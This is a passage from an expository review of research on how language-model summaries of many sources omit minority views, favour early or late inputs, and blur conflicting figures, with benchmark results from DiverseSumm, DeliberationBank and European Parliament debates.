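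The models in the original test are long out of date. Later studies have used the same stories to find out why summaries omit answers and how a system can include more of them.

### Building the list of answers

Huang and colleagues started with 400 recent Google News stories, each with about 40 articles, most of them from March 2023. They built the list with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021 and so could not have included these stories.

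For each story, GPT-3.5 wrote five questions about central facts and fifteen that called for opinions or predictions. The team kept a question only if at least 30% of the articles answered it and the answers differed. In a trial on ten stories, 10 out of 200 questions passed when the model wrote them from a single article, and 19 passed when it saw several representative articles at once.

GPT-3.5 then extracted the answers from every article, and a smaller program grouped answers that meant the same thing. After another pass to remove nonsensical answers, the team cut each story to ten articles, favouring those that answered the most questions. Human annotators then checked that each answer addressed its question and appeared in at least one article. The finished list averages 2.49 questions per story and 3.41 different answers per question, which makes roughly eight or nine key points per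 story.

In a small test on two stories, GPT-3.5 found only 64.6% of the answers. The team still preferred it to an older program that made fewer mistakes but found 43.8%, because wrong answers are easier to remove later than missed ones are to find. The annotators could delete wrong answers but did not search the articles for missing ones, so the list is incomplete, and a summary gets no credit for a differing answer that the list lacks.

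### Accurate summaries that omit most of the answers

Four models summarised the stories. Their instructions were to cover only diverse and conflicting information, leave out whatever all the articles agreed on, and not worry about length. A request for consensus therefore can't explain the low scores.

In 2023, GPT-4 and Vicuna could not process ten articles at once, so they first selected the five most important sentences from each article and then summarised those. The other two models processed all ten articles in full. Human raters judged whether the articles supported each sentence of a summary, and whether the summary contained each answer on the list.

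| Model | What it summarised | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | selected sentences | 95.63% | 36.58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16K | full articles | 98.44% | 35.66% |
| LongChat 7B | full articles | 92.49% | 30.04% |
| Vicuna 7B | selected sentences | 78.42% | 13.36% |

Only about one in 64 of GPT-3.5's sentences lacked support, but its summaries left out nearly two-thirds of the differing answers, or five or six of the eight or nine. Someone who checked every sentence against the articles would find almost nothing wrong and would not notice the missing answers.

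Huang and colleagues class GPT-3.5's summary of the insulin story as low-coverage because it includes little about the wider healthcare system. It does give the size of the price cuts, the monthly cap for patients on Medicare (the US public insurance scheme for older people), and critics' worry that people without insurance may still struggle to pay. A lenient rater might have given it partial credit, since one of the listed answers also concerns people who can't easily afford insulin.

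Lack of space is a weak explanation for the omissions. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) reused these ratings in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* and found that the summaries averaged about 200 words, compared with about 7,600 words of articles. Eight or nine short answers would nearly fit into 200 words, and the models could have written more.

### Which answers went missing

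Huang and colleagues looked for patterns using GPT-4 as the judge, because human ratings were too expensive. Its coverage scores agreed only moderately with people's, with a rank correlation of about 0.36 (1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation). The direction of the patterns below is therefore more reliable than their size.

Summaries were more likely to include an answer if many articles gave it. This tendency was stronger in the models that read the full articles, while the models that read selected sentences did better on rare answers. Huang and colleagues describe this as a difference between long-context and standard models, but the two groups also received different input. Taking five sentences from every article guarantees each one a place in the input, even if no other article shares its view. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect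 of selecting sentences.

Coverage was also better for questions beginning with "why" or "where" than for those beginning with "how" or "what". Huang and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that an article tends to state a reason or a place outright, whereas many "how" and "what" questions ask about implications, which a model has to piece together from several passages. The insulin question is of this kind.

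Larger models did somewhat better. Meta's Llama 2 scored 2.29 out of 5 for coverage in its smallest version and 2.81 in its largest, which has ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### Articles in the middle

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each summary with each of the ten articles. A high score suggests that the summary drew heavily on that article. Summaries from the more faithful models scored highest against the first and last articles and lower against those in between. The articles were in random order, so those in the middle weren't less important. Nelson Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern in question answering earlier in 2023 and named it "lost in the middle".

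The order of the sources can affect whose views appear in a summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal, who sorted tweets by dialect before a model summarised them. The summaries could favour whichever group's tweets came first.

Comparing the summary with each article, however, doesn't distinguish between saying little about an article and misreporting it. If a summary of five articles has five sentences, each correctly reporting a different article, then every article supports only one sentence and gets a score of 20%, although the summary contains no errors. To find out whether models also make more mistakes about the middle articles, Wan and colleagues matched each sentence to the article that best supported it and scored it against that article alone.

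Wan and colleagues did this for several models on six datasets. On four of them, with five documents or sections per summary, sentences about the middle documents or sections were generally less faithful than sentences about the first and last. On DiverseSumm, faithfulness followed a roughly straight trend across the ten articles, with no dip in the middle. Wan and colleagues think the instruction to compare the articles helped the models spread their attention. The evidence that models neglect the middle articles in DiverseSumm is therefore that summaries draw on them less, not that summaries make more errors about them.

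In another test, they put the important documents, meaning those most similar to a reference summary, at the start, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarise them all. On a set of research papers, faithfulness was 67.6% with the important documents first, 62.1% with them in the middle and 68.2% with them last. The order mattered far more on a set with 100 documents per summary, where faithfulness was 62.7% with the important documents first and 84.6% with them last. On two sets of scientific articles, faithfulness was slightly higher with the important sections in the middle. Moving the important articles to the front therefore doesn't reliably improve faithfulness.

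Wan and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-4o:

- **Focus instructions.** They told the model to focus on the documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. This helped for the top and bottom, but the model often failed to follow the instruction about the middle. On DiverseSumm, the best score for the middle articles came from telling it to focus on the bottom.
- **Hierarchical merging.** The model summarised each document separately and then merged the summaries, either two at a time or all at once.
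- **Incremental updating.** The model summarised the first document and then revised that summary after reading each further document.
- **Combining orders.** The model wrote a summary for every possible order of the documents and then combined the results.

The last three made the summaries less faithful than a single ordinary prompt did on every dataset. This is surprising because merging and updating let the model read one document at a time, which should keep it from overlooking the middle of the input. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary, which stayed faithful to the first document, or to focus on the latest document instead. The rewritten memory of Mobile-Agent-v2 carries a similar risk.

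Wan and colleagues did not tune their prompts carefully, so better versions of these methods may do less harm. They also measured faithfulness, and a method that lowers faithfulness could still raise coverage.

Position still affects newer models in related tasks other than summarisation. *MGAL* (2026), a test using long texts in several languages, found that models answered word and paragraph questions most accurately when the answer was near the beginning or end of the text and least accurately when it was in the middle. When the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, but the study attributes this to superficial cues.

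### Choosing key points before writing

A model given ten articles and a single prompt has to select content while it writes. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these tasks. A language model first turns each article into a list of one-sentence key points that make sense on their own. A mathematical procedure then selects a varied subset from all ten lists. Finally, the language model summarizes the selected points.

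The idea of selecting for variety is much older than language models. In 1998, Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance, a rule for ranking search results and choosing sentences for summaries. It adds one item at a time and prefers items that are relevant and also unlike those it has already chosen. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, uses a version that gives each candidate this score:

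score = importance − λ × (similarity to the most similar point already chosen)

The number λ sets how heavily the rule penalises overlap, and Guan uses 0.5. Suppose the rule has already chosen "the company cut its insulin price by 70%". One remaining candidate, "insulin now costs 70% less", has an importance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen point, so it scores 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. Another, "uninsured patients may still struggle to pay", has an importance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and is chosen next.

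Maximal marginal relevance never reconsiders an earlier choice. The procedure that Padmakumar and colleagues use, a determinantal point process, evaluates whole sets of points instead. It gives each possible set S a probability:

P(S) ∝ det(L_S)

L is a table with one row and one column for every key point. The entries off the diagonal show how similar each pair of points is, and those on the diagonal reflect each point's quality. L_S is the part of the table for the points in S. The determinant, det, is a single number calculated from L_S, and it shrinks as the points become more alike. The sign ∝ means that the probability is proportional to the determinant.

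For two points of quality 1 and similarity s, the determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s. This is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9, and 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 when it is 0.2, so a pair of distinct points has about five times the weight of a pair of near-duplicates. Choosing neither point has a weight of 1, as does choosing either one alone. If these two points were the only candidates, the procedure would choose both in about 6% of draws when they were near-duplicates and in 24% when they were distinct.

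One limitation is that the procedure can still favour points that many articles make, even though it avoids repetition. If only one article makes a point and nothing else resembles it, the procedure is equally likely to pick it or leave it out, so its chance is one in two. If all ten articles make a point in identical words, the procedure can pick any one of the ten versions or none of them, and all eleven options are equally likely. The point then gets in ten times out of eleven. Real key points overlap in more complicated ways than in this example.

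A second limitation, as Guan points out, is that programs that measure similarity tend to rate contradictory claims such as "30 killed" and "47 killed" as similar. A determinantal point process would then treat the two death tolls as near-duplicates and rarely select both, although DiverseSumm is designed to test for such differences. Guan's system avoids this by checking whether two claims imply each other before grouping them. On a set of news stories with human-made groupings, this check raised the share of correctly grouped pairs from 71% to 90%.

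Padmakumar and colleagues also adapted their method to what a particular user wants to know by multiplying each entry in the table by the relevance of the two points it compares. In the example with two points, halving the relevance of one quarters the pair's weight. The procedure then favors points that are both relevant and different from each other. On questions relevant to the user's request, GPT-4o's coverage was 64.1% with a single prompt, 66.1% with selection for variety alone and 69.7% with relevance included.

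### How much selection helped

For general summaries, Padmakumar and colleagues compared four methods. The model summarised the articles from one prompt, or wrote from all the extracted key points, from points GPT-4o had picked, or from points the determinantal point process had picked. GPT-4o then judged whether each summary answered the DiverseSumm questions correctly.

| Model | One prompt | All key points | Picked by GPT-4o | Picked by the point process |
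|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 55.2% | 54.4% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.8% | 56.8% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.3% | 34.6% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Every model got its best result with the point process. Coverage rose by 11 to 14 percentage points for three of the models but by only 3 for GPT-4o, which started with the highest score. Much of the gain came from making selection a separate step, whether the point process or the model did it. For GPT-4o, the point process was not significantly better than having the model select the points itself.

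Most stories have three questions or fewer, which makes small differences hard to detect. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write ten more questions for each article, or 100 per story. On these, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 48.1% with one prompt to 55.4% with the point process. They report that the point process significantly beat GPT-4o's own selection for all four models, but in their table GPT-3.5 has practically the same score, 38.5%, with either method.

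A longer summary has room to cover more. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama wrote summaries of about the same length whichever method they used. GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 925 words with the point process and 914 with one prompt. But Claude's summaries grew from 602 words to 890, so part of its 11-point gain may come from length.

Selection with the point process also raised coverage of articles in every position and reduced the differences between positions. With a single prompt, GPT-4o had covered the early articles best and Llama the late ones, while GPT-3.5 and Claude had covered the middle ones slightly less well. The smaller differences make sense because the language model extracts the points from each article separately and the selection does not depend on the articles' order.

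Choosing the same number of points at random gave lower coverage in most cases, so the gain doesn't come only from breaking the articles into points and shortening the list. Selecting original sentences instead of rewritten key points lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 50.9%, below what it achieved with one prompt. A key point can combine information from several sentences, and it still makes sense outside its article.

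The results also depend on a setting that controls how quickly similarity falls as two points become less alike. Claude's coverage ranged from 52.0% to 63.5% across the values tried. A poor setting could cancel more than half of Claude's gain over a single prompt.

This method resembles the hierarchical merging that made summaries less faithful in the tests by Wan and colleagues, since both process the articles one by one and rewrite the results. Padmakumar and colleagues count a question as covered only if the answer in the summary matches the article, so errors in those answers lower the score, but false statements about other things don't. Their coverage figures therefore don't show whether the extra rewriting introduces errors elsewhere. The method also doesn't account for how reliable each article is. Because it looks for variety, it is more likely to select an unfounded claim that appears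 in only one of the ten articles.

### Scores for newer models

The newest coverage scores on DiverseSumm come from Guan, who ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 245 stories in mid-2026. The system extracts claims from each article and the exact words that support them. It groups equivalent claims, marks contradictions, selects claims by the rule described above and writes a summary that links every sentence to its sources. These summaries covered 58% of the differing facts. With the same model, an earlier method that selects passages from the articles before writing covered 47%.

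Those figures are no higher than the 59.2% for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether models have improved. The two studies scored coverage differently, and Guan limited the final text to 768 tokens, which is shorter than many of the summaries in the earlier study.

Guan also measured how often summaries reported conflicts, where two articles gave incompatible values for the same detail. A conflict counted as reported only if the summary gave both versions and attributed each to an article that contained it. Guan's system did this for 61% of the conflicts, the earlier selection method for 22%, and the same model with a single prompt for 18%. The single-prompt summaries typically gave one version as though the articles agreed.

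One of Guan's examples is a drug recall. The company said an impurity came from an outside supplier, but government investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. The single-prompt summary mentioned the supplier and left out the investigators' finding. A reader would learn the company's explanation but not that anyone disputed it.

The single prompt asked for a summary with citations. A prompt that specifically asked for disagreements, like the one Huang and colleagues used, might have done better. Guan does not report how well the single prompt covered differing facts, so the study can't show how much the extra steps improve that coverage. On another news dataset, with about three articles per story, the system with the extra steps cost roughly eight times as much as a single prompt.

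Liu and colleagues included 200 DiverseSumm stories in their comparison of human summaries with those of recent models, but their five-point ratings don't measure how many of the listed answers a summary contains. The comparison on this dataset also needs care because Liu and colleagues say their human summaries came from the original releases, while Wan and colleagues note that DiverseSumm has no reference summaries. Its reference is the list of questions and answers.

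A more capable model does not necessarily get a higher coverage score. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower in some settings even though its summaries read well. The model often wrote shorter, more abstract summaries that included fewer of the specific details on the scoring list.

No one appears to have published DiverseSumm coverage scores for the strongest models of late 2026, either with a single prompt or with a separate selection step. Huang and colleagues chose news that was too recent for GPT-3.5 to have seen in training, but a new test on the same stories would lack that safeguard because today's models may well have been trained on those articles.

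## Thousands of opinions in a public consultation

When models summarised ten news articles, they were most likely to leave out the answers that few articles gave. A public consultation may have a thousand sources, each a few sentences long, and some views come from only one person. Governments have reason to want a language model's help with this reading. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that anyone can comment on a proposed regulation, whereas citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. They add that agencies struggle to use so many comments, which often duplicate each other.

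### Four scores and a trained judge

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of this kind. The team collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions asked people to take a side, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

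Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six to each. Every judge first wrote down their own opinion on the question and then gave the summary four scores from 1 to 5:

- **Representativeness:** how far the summary reflects the judge's own opinion.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it provides.
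- **Neutrality:** whether it gives a balanced view of the issue.
- **Policy approval:** whether the judge would want policymakers to use it when making decisions.

Representativeness is the measure most similar to coverage, but it doesn't require a list of key points. Each person checks the summary only for their own opinion and can give partial credit.

Human judging on this scale is expensive, so the team used most of these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model. It receives the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four scores that person would give. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, while most ordinary LLM judges needed more than eight. Scoring one summary against 1,000 opinions would take DeliberationJudge about half a minute and most of the other judges more than two hours.

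On 900 cases kept back from training, the judge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lead was smaller for representativeness, the score that matters most for minority opinions, where the trained judge reached 0.47 and GPT-5 reached 0.37 after seeing five worked examples. No judge could come close to 1, because only one person rated each case and two people with similar opinions may rate the same summary differently.

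The judge does much worse on unfamiliar subjects. On newly collected opinions about school phone bans and flexible working, the correlation between its ratings and people's ratings fell to 0.20 for representativeness and 0.05 for informativeness. A city using it to check summaries of a bus lane consultation would have little reason to trust the result.

The team used the judge to compare 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Average scores across the four qualities ran from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Eleven of the 18 models did better on the two-sided questions than on the open ones. The team thinks two clear positions are easier to summarise than a wide range of views.

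The current version of the paper tests whether the order of the opinions affects the summary and finds no meaningful sensitivity. Its introduction still lists "order bias" among the problems it identifies, which may be left over from an earlier draft. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeliberationBank, cite the study in 2026 as evidence that summaries are sensitive to input order, but the current version provides no evidence of a position effect in summaries of short opinions.

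### Two ways to find a minority

In a separate experiment on minority opinions, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of the tariff and AI questions. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once. The team then compared the average representativeness of minority opinions with that of the rest, using two definitions of a minority.

Under the first definition, contributors were in the minority if they said in the survey that they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who said it didn't differ, or who weren't sure, formed the comparison group.

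The second definition was based on how unusual an opinion's content was, rather than what people thought of their own opinions. A program turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, which serve as coordinates that place opinions with similar meanings close together. It then calculated each opinion's local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the opinion's surroundings are with how crowded its 20 nearest neighbours' surroundings are. If the neighbours' surroundings are on average three times as crowded, the factor is about 3. On a map, a house a kilometre outside a dense village would have a high factor, but a farm a kilometre from the next farm would have a factor of about 1 if all the farms around it were equally far apart.

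The team ran this separately within groups of opinions. It divided the tariff opinions into positive, negative and neutral, and took the tenth with the highest factors from each group, 108 opinions in total. On AI, where there are no sides to take, it used eight groups of similar topics. A tariff outlier may therefore agree with hundreds of other people about whether tariffs are good, but for an unusual reason.

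| Group compared with the rest | Tariffs | AI's effect on life |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in a minority | up to 0.08 lower | about 0.02 lower |
| Outliers in content | about 0.03 lower | about 0.04 lower |

The self-reported minority scored lower with every model, and the outliers scored lower with most. As a check, the team picked a random group of opinions, in the same proportion as the outliers. The average score of this group differed from that of the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so neither chance nor the small size of the minority group explains the gaps.

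The two definitions of a minority opinion pick out almost entirely different people, so feeling outnumbered is a very weak sign that one's opinion is in fact unusual. Of the tariff opinions that met at least one definition, only 9% met both, and on AI the figure was just under 10%. If the paper's "intersection rate" for tariffs, 0.018, is a share of all 1,000 opinions, then 18 opinions met both definitions, while two unrelated sets of the same sizes would share about 12 by chance.

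The team read examples to understand why summaries underrepresent both groups. One person in the self-reported minority wasn't sure whether tariffs would help or hurt and wanted more data. Another valued AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without being judged. The team thinks people in this minority often write with less confidence or clarity, which makes their opinions easy for a model to overlook. The outliers included someone who welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race, and someone who uses AI to ferment kombucha. The team thinks models leave out opinions like these because they concentrate on the dominant patterns in each group.

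The explanation for the outliers fits what happened with the news articles. The explanation for the self-reported minority is harder to accept, because the team describes these opinions as close in content to many mainstream ones, and a summary that covers the mainstream should cover them too. Perhaps the models turn "I'm not sure" into a definite position, or leave out doubt because it doesn't look like an argument. The team didn't test either possibility.

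### How much a gap of 0.08 matters

The gaps are larger than they look, because the ratings cover only the middle half of the scale from 0 to 1. The team widened the scale to make room for a second task, in which people compared two summaries. A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so one point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125. The largest gap on tariffs, 0.08, is therefore almost two-thirds of a rating point, and the smallest gap, 0.02 on AI, is about a sixth of a point.

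The best and worst of the 18 models were at most about 0.1 apart on representativeness. For someone in the self-reported minority on tariffs, the disadvantage could be nearly as large as that gap.

An average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. Suppose an opinion scores 0.60 if the summary reflects it and 0.30 if the summary omits it. A gap of 0.08 could then mean that the summary omitted about a quarter of the minority opinions and reflected the rest as well as everyone else's, or that it reflected every minority opinion slightly less well. The published averages fit both explanations, but omitting opinions would be a much more serious fault in a consultation.

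My main doubt concerns the judge.

DeliberationJudge, which produced the scores, may be worse at matching an opinion to a summary that reflects it when the opinion is unusually worded. Part of the gap would then be the judge's error. The random groups can't rule this out, because most of the opinions in them are ordinary. Asking the 1,000 contributors whether the summaries reflect their opinions would be more convincing.

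### Whether a short summary has to drop rare views

A page can't fit 1,000 opinions, so one could argue that a fair summary gives its space to the views that most people hold. Some formal definitions of fairness support this. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies how to pick a few opinions to represent many participants. One such definition, justified representation, protects a group that shares an opinion only if the group is large enough to deserve a place. With seven places and 1,000 participants, that takes about 143 people, so a view held by 20 isn't guaranteed one.

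Other definitions lead to the opposite result. *WARP* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about a community's opinions, includes a version of fairness that rewards each distinct viewpoint, even if rare ones get more than their share of the space. US law on new regulations is similar. *DOCKET* (2026) explains that anyone may submit views and agencies must answer the significant ones. If one engineer spots a flaw in a safety rule, the agency needs to know about it even if nobody else supports the engineer's comment.

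The choice depends on what the summary is for. If it is a substitute for a poll, proportions matter most, although a count would work better. If officials want to know which arguments they have to deal with, the summary should include a rare argument rather than repeat a common one. Even then, few people would mind if it left out the kombucha. Representativeness doesn't measure whether an opinion matters to the decision, so by that standard this omission is as bad as the loss of an important objection.

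A short text can still cover a range of views. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), language models played the members of six Swiss political parties and discussed 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. The resulting statements were limited to 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, but generally covered more of the range of views within a party than its own press release did. Press releases are easy to beat on this measure because they are meant to present a united party, and the views in the experiment came from simulated politicians. A party also has a narrower range of opinions than 1,000 members of the public.

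The instructions may also affect how well a summary covers minority opinions. DeliberationBank's prompt was for an "overall summary" and didn't mention them. Aghaebe and colleagues describe an approach in which the model first works out how often each opinion occurs and then writes the summary. This can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but smaller models often struggle with the counting.

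### Speakers in the European Parliament

The contributors to DeliberationBank are anonymous, so a summary can reflect a view without saying whose it is. In a parliamentary debate, readers also need to know who said what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested four models on 93 debates from the European Parliament in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*. Their revised study, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, uses 50 debates from 2005 and 2006 because they needed official translations as well as the original speeches, and the Parliament later stopped publishing the translations.

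Those 50 debates contain 1,242 speeches, about 25 per debate. Five models summarised each debate in four ways, using both the official English text and the original languages each time, which produced 2,000 summaries. The team scored each speaker separately, with the same reconstruction method as in the toy debate. A speaker the summary ignores scores about 0, but no speaker is likely to score near 1, because a summary has no room for a whole speech.

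The method depends on a sound reconstruction. Three experts checked it for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extractions accurate. Using other models for this step gave similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order in any of them. It also lowered GPT-5's scores overall, perhaps because the model spread the same amount of text more thinly across speakers.

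Hierarchical summarisation worked better. The model first summarises each speech under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and any proposal. In the deeper version, it then summarises the material under each heading across all speeches and combines these summaries into the final text. The table shows scores calculated from the study's published statistical model for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last.

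| Model | First, single step | Middle, single step | Last, single step | First, deeper version | Middle, deeper version | Last, deeper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
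| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The deeper version narrowed the differences between speakers in every model, and speakers in the middle always gained. Some of the narrowing came from losses for other speakers. With Haiku, the first speaker lost 0.09, while the one in the middle gained only 0.03. Gemma 3's summaries represented all speakers almost equally, but poorly.

The number of levels also matters. When Phi-4 summarised the speeches separately but skipped the grouping by issue, position, argument and proposal, its summaries favoured late speakers much more strongly. The same coefficients imply a score of 0.55 for the last speaker and 0.08 for one in the middle. Gemma 3 changed in the same direction. Splitting up the work is therefore not enough to remove this bias, at least for small models.

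This may help explain why merging separate summaries reduced faithfulness in Wan and colleagues' tests. Cunningham and colleagues attribute their better results to the fixed headings, which specify what the model should keep from each speech. Unlike a faithfulness score, the parliamentary score also falls when a summary leaves out a speaker.

Speakers of languages with less text online were still at a disadvantage with hierarchical summarisation. The team estimated the amount of text from the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. These speakers scored lower even when the model worked from the official English translation. The translations may have lost some content, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. This result is less certain than the one about speaking order, because the dataset has few speeches in these languages and the scoring program may be less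 reliable for them.

The Claude models also represented speakers from left-of-centre groups more fully than speakers from other groups. Phi-4 showed a similar tendency, but only with hierarchical summarisation. When it summarised in a single step, it ignored so many speakers that differences between parties didn't show. The gap between groups arose mainly because the summaries omitted more of the other groups' speeches.

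## Reviews and histories that contradict each other

A summary of film reviews or history articles is usually written in a single voice, unlike a parliamentary record, which keeps each speaker's name beside the speech. The summary has to state something even where its sources contradict each other.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) gives the example of one source that puts casualties at 15,000 and another that puts them at 1,500. A model that averages them writes 8,250, a figure that neither source gives. A model that follows the majority writes 15,000 if more of its sources repeat that number. A vaguer summary might say "heavy casualties", which is consistent with both sources but hides a tenfold difference. Even "between 1,500 and 15,000" is slightly misleading, because it suggests shared uncertainty when each source states one definite number.

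Asking for one coherent text encourages these errors, because two incompatible figures make a text less coherent and the model may drop one of them. Aghaebe and colleagues stress that the model has enough information at this point. It settles the conflict while choosing its words, so the finished text shows no sign of it. This blurring, which P7 warned about after using the phone assistant, can also erase minority opinions from a consultation.

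### Whether the verdict follows the reviews

DeYoung, Martinez, Marshall and Wallace studied an early version of the problem in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024), using film reviews and medical reviews of clinical trials. A summary of film reviews should reflect the critics' overall opinion, and a summary of trials should reflect whether the results, taken together, show that the treatment works. The team compared the verdict in each summary with the verdict that the inputs supported. They tested models ranging from small ones trained for summarisation to GPT-4.

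The models only partly followed the balance of their inputs. Their verdicts changed too much when the same reviews were reordered, which should have had no effect, and too little when the proportion of positive to negative reviews changed.

To fix this, they generated several deliberately different summaries and kept the one whose verdict best matched the inputs. Suppose the reviews of a film average 0.7 on a scale from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), and four candidate summaries score 0.95, 0.9, 0.72 and 0.3. The system would choose the one at 0.72. If every candidate were far from 0.7, it would produce no summary.

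This corrects a verdict that is too kind or too harsh, but it doesn't ensure that the summary reports disagreement. Ten lukewarm reviews average 0.5, and so do five raves and five pans. A summary that calls the film middling matches the target in both cases, although no critic in the second case thinks it is.

### Merging the opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues use a formula, rather than the model that writes the text, to settle disagreements between reviews. They tested this method on 914 films with an average of 94 short reviews each. A large Qwen2.5 model first marks each review as positive or negative on up to seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. The formula merges these marks into one verdict per aspect. A language model then turns each verdict into a short sentence, such as one saying that the pacing feels uneven, and joins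 the sentences into a paragraph.

The formula comes from belief merging, a branch of logic that deals with combining inconsistent sets of beliefs. With seven aspects and two possible verdicts on each, there are 128 possible overall descriptions of a film. For each description w, the formula adds up its disagreement with every critic c on every aspect a:

D(w) = Σ_c Σ_a |w_a − c_a|

Here w_a is 1 if the description is positive about the aspect and 0 if it is negative, and c_a is the critic's score on the same scale. The formula skips aspects that a critic doesn't mention. The system chooses the description with the smallest total, and if several tie, it averages them.

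The following invented example has three critics and three aspects.

| | Plot | Script | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | good | good | bad |
| Critic B | good | bad | good |
| Critic C | bad | good | good |
| Merged verdict | good | good | good |

The merged verdict differs from each critic on one aspect, so its total is 3. Adopting critic A's opinion unchanged would give 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and every other description also totals at least 4. Every critic found a fault in this film, but the merged verdict includes none. The method has therefore produced a position that no critic holds, before a language model has written anything.

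The formula treats the aspects independently, so if critics' marks are simply positive or negative, the verdict on each aspect follows the majority and is mixed only if the sides are exactly equal. If 60 critics praise the pacing and 34 complain about it, the writing model receives the verdict "positive" and no information about the 34 complaints. Aghaebe and colleagues nevertheless present the formula's result as a compromise and contrast it with majority voting.

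The team compared this method with two that leave the merging to the language model. In Fusion-of-N, which they adapted for this task, the model is prompted to fuse all the reviews into one summary. In QA prompting, the model answers questions about the reviews before summarizing them. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several qualities, including how well they covered the important opinions and how clearly they showed disagreements, which the team called contrast.

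| Model | Coverage, Fusion-of-N | Coverage, merged first | Contrast, Fusion-of-N | Contrast, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging first greatly improved the two Llama models' poor scores but made little difference to the Qwen models, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on contrast. The team ran QA prompting on the four open models, and all of them scored below 3 on contrast. Yet one of these models with QA prompting had the best BERTScore in the comparison, which is another sign that overall similarity is a poor guide to whether a summary conveys disagreement.

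The Llama models' improvement could come from a shorter input as much as from the merging rule. Given the 94 reviews of the film *The Words*, both models responded with programming code or instructions for writing code instead of a summary. The merging method gave them seven short sentences, which are much easier to handle, and neither of the other methods gave the small models such a short input.

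I also doubt that the contrast score measures what its name suggests. The summaries of *The Words* written from merged verdicts contrast strong performances with a weak plot, rather than one group of critics with another. The writing model usually has no information about how critics split over any single aspect, so a score of 6.79 for reporting such splits is hard to explain unless the judge gives credit for both kinds of contrast. The team inspected summaries for 50 films by hand and saw the same pattern as in the scores, but it had picked films on which the scores clearly diverged.

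Giving the writing model a count, such as "60 of 94 critics praised the pacing", might fix much of this. The change would be small because the system already has a mark for every critic and aspect. An ordinary program would do the counting, so the approach could work even with small models. The study doesn't test it.

### Asking the model to keep the conflict

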